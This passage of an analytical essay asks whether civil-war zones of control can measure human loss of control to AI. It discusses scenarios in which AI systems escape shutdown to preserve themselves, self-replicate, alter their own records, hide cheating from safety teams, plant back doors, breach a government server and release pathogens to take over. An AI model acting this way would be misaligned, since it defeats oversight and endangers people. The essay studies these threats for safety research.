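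Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Services Australia could repair its portal, so the breach stays below Level 4 under this test. If any measurable harm were enough for Level 4, the cost of the repair might put the breach there.

The levels have an advantage over a dollar estimate because they can rise before anything expensive happens. The institute expects people to lose control mostly gradually, as a model first withholds information, then misleads people and then acts against their intentions. A government that waited for $1.4 billion in damage would miss all three steps.

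The weakness is that the lower levels depend on what people have noticed. OpenAI's review documented the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, so someone who set the warning level in early July would have had no reason to count it. Kalyvas's coding of Greek villages had a similar problem with secret rebel organisations. Better monitoring could also raise the warning level even if AI systems behaved as before, much as a district with more journalists has more recorded attacks.

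### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that most writers on loss of control, including Stix and colleagues, never define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goal can't be something that will happen whatever people do, so nobody controls the sunrise.

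This definition starts from what people want to do and not from what they can make an AI system do. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. In the same way, people might be able to switch off every AI system and still be unable to get what they need. Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
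- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the people and systems involved must be compatible enough to work together.

Control can fail at any of these points, and people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. For example, if people flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges may become unable to decide cases properly.

Chin and colleagues also argue that control isn't all or nothing. It depends on who is trying to achieve a goal, which could be one person, an organised group such as a company or government, or humanity as a whole. It also depends on the level of the goal, since a group can lose control of a minor goal and keep control of the larger goal that the minor one was meant to serve.

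The Medicare breach looks different for each group involved. OpenAI wanted an agent to research medical spending, but the agent broke into a government server, and OpenAI failed to detect the breach for weeks. Services Australia failed to keep its internal files private and learned of this from an email 12 weeks later, but it could still decide what to do and repair the website. At a higher level, the Australian government could still run Medicare, and it responded to the breach by setting a new goal of regulating AI companies.

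This description has more detail than "Deviation" or "Level 2", and it shows that the worst failure for Services Australia was in sensing. It also shows how broad the definition is, because a human hacker who used the same flaw would have caused the same loss of control for the agency. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control, as they define them, have existed for a long time, so a researcher interested in AI would have to work out separately how much of a loss was due to AI.

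The definition also leaves the meaning of "reliably" to the people who set the goal. If Services Australia's goal was to prevent every intrusion, one breach shows that it wasn't in control, but if the goal was to keep patients' records private, it may never have lost control. Two observers could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

### Does any of these scales show where people have lost control?

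Kalyvas's five zones show who rules a place at a given time, and how completely. The table compares this with what each approach to AI measures.

| Approach | What it measures | Medicare breach | Does it show where control was lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | When one group's remaining influence mostly ends | No clear effect | No |
| Stix and colleagues | The damage an event causes | Deviation | No |
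| Institute for Security and Technology | Evidence of warning signs | Probably Level 2 | Only whether signs appear in research or real use, and how widely |
| Chin and colleagues | Whether a person or group can set and achieve goals | Services Australia lost control of access to some files | Yes, but without a fixed set of steps |

Some of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues reviewed do contain this information. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop operating until people take the systems offline. A map of that scenario could show which hospitals and ports people lost control of and when they regained it. The score reflects only the total cost, so a disaster that ruined one country would get the same score as an equally expensive one spread across fifty.

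Harm, like violence in civil wars, is also a poor substitute for control, because full control can exist without either. Suppose an AI system runs a port efficiently and nobody can switch it off or change its instructions. It would score zero on the dollar scale because it causes no economic damage. It might not raise the warning level either, unless someone tried to shut it down and failed. The definition used by Chin and colleagues would cover this case, because the port authority can still get ships unloaded but can no longer change the goal, for example by closing the port in a storm.

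Conversely, an AI system might set off a war that kills millions before people shut it down. Stix and colleagues would class this as Bounded Loss of Control and give it a high score, even though the AI system might control nothing afterwards.

Chin and colleagues come closest to Kalyvas's zones because they ask who has control and of what. To turn their answers into a scale, a researcher would need steps that different observers could apply in the same way, like those Kalyvas based on garrisons and movement at night. For the port, an observer could check whether staff can see what the AI system is doing, whether it follows their instructions, and whether they shut it down in a recent test.

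Such a scale would have its own blind spots, including brief intrusions. The OpenAI agent got into the Medicare server, took some data and, as far as OpenAI could tell, kept no access, which is more like a raid on a village than an occupation. A map of control drawn in July 2026 would have placed the server fully under Services Australia, which did run it, but would not have shown that an AI agent had recently broken in.

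## Whether AI takeover scenarios unfold zone by zone

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the detailed accounts of one come from written scenarios and role-playing exercises. These are evidence of what their authors and participants find plausible, not of what will happen. But they describe which machines, countries and institutions people would lose, and in what order, so a reader can check whether they include anything a graded map could record.

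When applying Kalyvas's zones to AI takeover, we treat human governments and companies as the incumbents and AI systems as the insurgents. Zone 1 then means full human control and zone 5 full AI control. The scenarios don't use these zones, so any zone number for an event in them is an interpretation.

### An attack by an unknown enemy

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the American research organisation RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The fourth group was made up of officials only, and nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

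In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

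In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

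The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who had attacked could rule out the right response. So participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In the first turn, the participants didn't know what kind of enemy they had. In the second, they knew the enemy but not which machines it was using. This is a version of Kalyvas's identification problem, though Smith and colleagues don't mention it.

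Participants noted that the government could see little of what the AI was doing and would need the owners and operators of the affected networks to inform it, much as an army in a civil war relies on villagers. The counterattacks they discussed ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In Kalyvas's terms, the first resembles selective violence and the second indiscriminate violence. Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down particular systems but doubted that the government could do it.

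The exercise is good evidence of what the participants thought they would need to know, but weak evidence of how an attack would go, because RAND's researchers wrote the attack and chose one in which people lose control of AI. The findings also rest on notes of the discussions, with no count of how many participants favoured each response.

### Rogue copies and a settlement in space

*AI 2027* is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds increasingly capable AI systems. Alvin Ånestrand wrote a variant, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which AI systems copy themselves from server to server without human oversight.

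In the scenario, the first wave of these "rogue AIs" begins in mid-2026, after someone releases a capable model that anyone can download. By November 2026, there are about 100,000 copies. About 70% try to make money, often for the people who launched them, and 20% carry out cyberwarfare with government resources. Another 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% have destructive ones. Governments could eliminate them all only by shutting down most data centres, which isn't a viable option, so they hunt the most harmful copies first.

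In early 2027 a more capable model, Agent-2, leaks to criminals and replaces most of the earlier copies. The number of copies reaches about a million by April. Many countries make it a crime to pay a rogue AI, while others welcome the extra labour. In October, OpenBrain's Agent-4 escapes because the company plans to replace it with a safer system, and begins building a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly building an AI system and introducing secure hardware that rogue AIs can't use. Agent-5 then negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space.

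The table suggests the closest zone for each stage.

| Stage | Situation | Closest zone |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in late 2026 | Owners run them, but rogue copies rent space there in secret | 2 |
| Countries that accept rogue labour | The government and the rogue AIs both operate openly | 3 |
| Systems that Agent-4 reaches in late 2027 | Both sides have access and compete for control | 3 or 4 |
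| Earth after the settlement | Two blocs of countries live under a superintelligent AI bound by treaty | Unclear |
| Agent-5's territory in space | Agent-5 rules alone | 5 |

Control is contested for most of the story, and both sides use the same machines. The settlement replaces this fragmented sovereignty with something closer to segmented sovereignty. The rogue AIs are not one side, though. A two-sided scale would treat a copy that sends its earnings to its owner as an ally of a copy that attacks a water plant, because both count as rogue.

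Control varies even more clearly by country in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, the American government orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 because it probably has goals its makers didn't intend. Agent-4 has already copied itself elsewhere. It publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and offers its services to dozens of governments.

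Over a dozen countries, including Brazil, India and Russia, refuse American inspections and start using Agent-4. Others accept a share of American computing power and let inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. Control also varies by function. Many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles, but no AI system gets into any country's nuclear command.

Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they negotiate with the Americans' AI system, Elara-3. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* argued that these shares would amount to ownership because another AI system, Consensus-1, could stop anyone from taking more. Kalyvas says a side controls a place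 if it can keep its rival out, but here a third party, Consensus-1, does that for everyone.

The deal resembles the bargains in Kikuta and colleagues' model, including what they call the cost of peace. To keep the deal, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months and watch closely for hidden data centres and biological weapons.

Two scenarios end with AI systems holding parts of space, but they lend each other little support because both are variants of *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 in the second comes from the original, and its writer chose to depict a deal that holds, largely because the alternative was harder to model. Kokotajlo, who helped to shape the scenario, found its sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs.

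### Influence lost one function at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system escaping, attacking or planning it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things people want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems do all this work better or more cheaply, companies and states will have less need to please people, and voting and consumer choice will also have less influence.

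One loss could lead to another through taxes. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states funded by oil revenue. It could pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss in each area. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford food or energy, or have to obey laws they can't understand.

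This is control by function, like the control over courts and taxes that Bahiss and colleagues studied. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it with indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. A village leaves zone 1 when insurgents gain access to it, but people could lose control of a tax system without anyone trying to take it, so there might be no rival side at the other end of the scale.

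Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out people who fight back, and that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence to it. The outcome would also differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ.

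The criticism about feedback is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and argue that trying to make them do so may backfire. They also explain why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and AI-run police could predict and prevent unrest.

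Jedlička's history shows that people resist, but it doesn't show that they succeed, and the paper accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account AI removes that need. When people resist could matter more than how many do. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people's expectations of powerful AI set off before it arrives. People who resisted at that stage would still have leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper also allows that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in charge.

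In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe three steps that a gradual process would have to go through to end in catastrophe. People would first hand over important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way to get it back. Each step needs its own argument. Evidence that people have handed over decisions doesn't show that they have lost control permanently, because they may still be able to overrule the AI system, replace it or change the arrangement.

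By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues make a detailed case for the first two steps and a less detailed one for the third. Their case for the third relies heavily on AI-run security forces and on losses in one area making losses in the others harder to repair. It also follows that a map of functions should record who performs each function now and whether people could take it back.

### Waiting, then acting everywhere

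In sudden takeover scenarios, there may be nothing unusual to map until the end. Ånestrand's earlier post *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares several such scenarios and notes that Agent-5 in *AI 2027* waits until it is sure of success before trying to dominate the world.

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, one of the scenarios he summarises, an AI system called U3 escapes unnoticed while other copies keep working for the company that made it. It gets scientists to test biological weapons by telling them they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. In June 2026 it releases pathogens in 30 major cities, and by the end of the year it has defeated the remaining human resistance.

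Before June, a map based on who appeared to be in charge would have put almost every company and ministry in zone 1. After June, control varies from place to place for about six months. Criminal groups and cults that U3 vaccinated in advance help it build industrial bases. Other survivors can get vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender.

The takeover is much faster in the story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, where an AI system called Clippy takes over a billion devices and wipes out humanity within a month of its arrival. Governments try to lock down the internet, but this mainly stops companies that obey the rules, and most of the compromised networks keep running. Obeying offers no protection, as is also the case with indiscriminate violence in a civil war.

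### What would stand for a village

A village has a location and a boundary, and an observer can find out who sleeps there. No unit in an AI scenario has all these features. The table lists four candidate units. The checks in it are suggestions based on Kalyvas's rules and don't come from the scenarios.

| Unit | What an observer could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Who can enter, inspect the machines and cut the power | One building runs software for many customers |
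| Network | Whose commands the devices carry out | It has no clear edge, and access can change within minutes |
| Ministry | Who makes decisions and who can reverse them | Its software may run in another country |
| Company | Whether managers can overrule or replace the AI system | They may approve decisions they don't understand |

A data centre is the best counterpart to a zone for measuring control of ground, and the American inspectors in the AI Futures Project scenario use it that way. A ministry or company is a better unit for measuring control of decisions. The two units could give opposite results, since a ministry's officials might follow an AI system's advice on everything while humans firmly control the data centre that runs it.

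Kalyvas's requirement that a side be able to move safely by night as well as by day applies quite well to AI takeover. For an AI system, the equivalent of night would be any time when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. People would have full control only if they could inspect the system, change its instructions and switch it off at such times. Agent-4 promises host governments that they can shut it down whenever they like. A government could test that promise most reliably by trying to shut it down without warning.

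Ånestrand's scenario has a counterpart to denunciation. A cloud company notices that some of its customers are probably copies of Agent-2. It expects the authorities to confiscate the evidence and pay nothing, so someone there copies the model and sells access to it. Kalyvas's formula can describe the choice of whether to report the copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting is worth 5 to the company and carries a 50% chance of a confiscation that would cost it 40. The expected value of reporting is then 5 − 0.5 × 40 = −15. If the government covered nine-tenths of the loss, it would be 5 − 0.5 × 4 = +3, though selling access might still pay better.

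An informer in a civil war fears the rival side, whereas a cloud company fears its own government, which could solve much of the problem by compensating the company.

AI systems can also inform on each other. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human scientists can't tell which system to believe, much as armed sides in a civil war can't check most denunciations.

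Parity is the hardest part of the measure to apply to AI takeover. If operators and an AI system can each change what a power grid does, an observer might put the grid in zone 3. That might describe control of the grid accurately, but it gives no reason to expect quiet. Kalyvas predicts quiet at parity because neighbours fear revenge, and that reason doesn't apply to a power grid.

### Where the comparison breaks down

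Software can copy itself, whereas rebels who lose a village have to go somewhere else and can't defend two villages with the same fighters. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies can copy AI systems for the cost of the computing power and use them anywhere. When OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, American data centres return to zone 1, but copies survive abroad. If authorities cleared 99 of 100 infected data centres, a map would show an almost complete victory, but the remaining copy could spread again.

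An AI system may not need any particular piece of ground, but it would still need machines to run on somewhere. Ånestrand told a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his scenario that Agent-2 was too large for the number of rogue copies to exceed a few million. In the scenario, Agent-4 seeks out governments partly because they have computing power, and the settlement with Agent-5 follows an effort to cut rogue AIs off from computing power. The share of the world's computing power that each side can use may therefore be a more informative measure than the number of data centres it has reached.

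The second difficulty is that one model can run in many institutions at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may then happen together. Suppose forty ministries each use a separate AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of turning against its users in a given year. The chance that at least one ministry loses control is about 33%, and the chance that all forty do is practically zero. If they all use the same model, and it turns against all of them or none, both chances are 1%. In both cases, the map would show all forty ministries in zone 1 the day before any system turned.

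This resembles the chain of surrendering garrisons in Granovetter's model, but it could happen faster, because copies of one AI model might pursue the same goals together without waiting for each other.

The last difficulty is that an AI system may obey only because people are watching. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a company called NeuroMorph sees its AI systems cheating less often, but its safety team discovers that much of the apparent improvement is cheating that has become harder to catch. A ministry that relied on such figures would record zone 1 when zone 2 was more accurate.

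An AI model's hidden goals also matter more than a farmer's hidden sympathies, because one farmer can't decide a war, but a capable model running in thousands of institutions might be able to. If it had hidden goals, its obedience today would be a poor guide to what it would do once it could win.

### Which description suits which scenario

Kulveit and colleagues suggest their own measures, but for the other scenarios, the choice between a map of control and a date of takeover is inferred from the events.

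Grading control place by place suits the two scenarios in which AI systems spread among data centres and countries. It also suits the second turn of RAND's exercise, where officials would need to know which systems to isolate and which governments were cooperating. A map of AI control should mark places nobody has inspected separately from places inspectors have found clear. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 secretly adds back doors to military software even where governments haven't put it in charge, so a map of its official hosts would understate its reach.

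Gradual disempowerment is better measured by the degree of AI control over each function. If Jedlička is right that countries will diverge, the best record would be a grid with a row for each function and a column for each country. One country might have AI-run courts and human soldiers, and its neighbour the reverse. A single date for the takeover would be hard to defend, but the year in which a country could no longer take a function back would be worth recording if anyone could identify it.

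A date describes a sudden takeover better than zones do, because people seem to be in full control almost everywhere until the AI system acts. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and includes the sudden kind among those on which leading AI companies typically base their capability tests. Such tests could give warning of a takeover that a map of apparent control would miss.

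Even then, someone has to choose which event sets the date. In the U3 story, the release of the pathogens would be the easiest event to record, but U3's unnoticed escape may have mattered more to anyone hoping to prevent the release.
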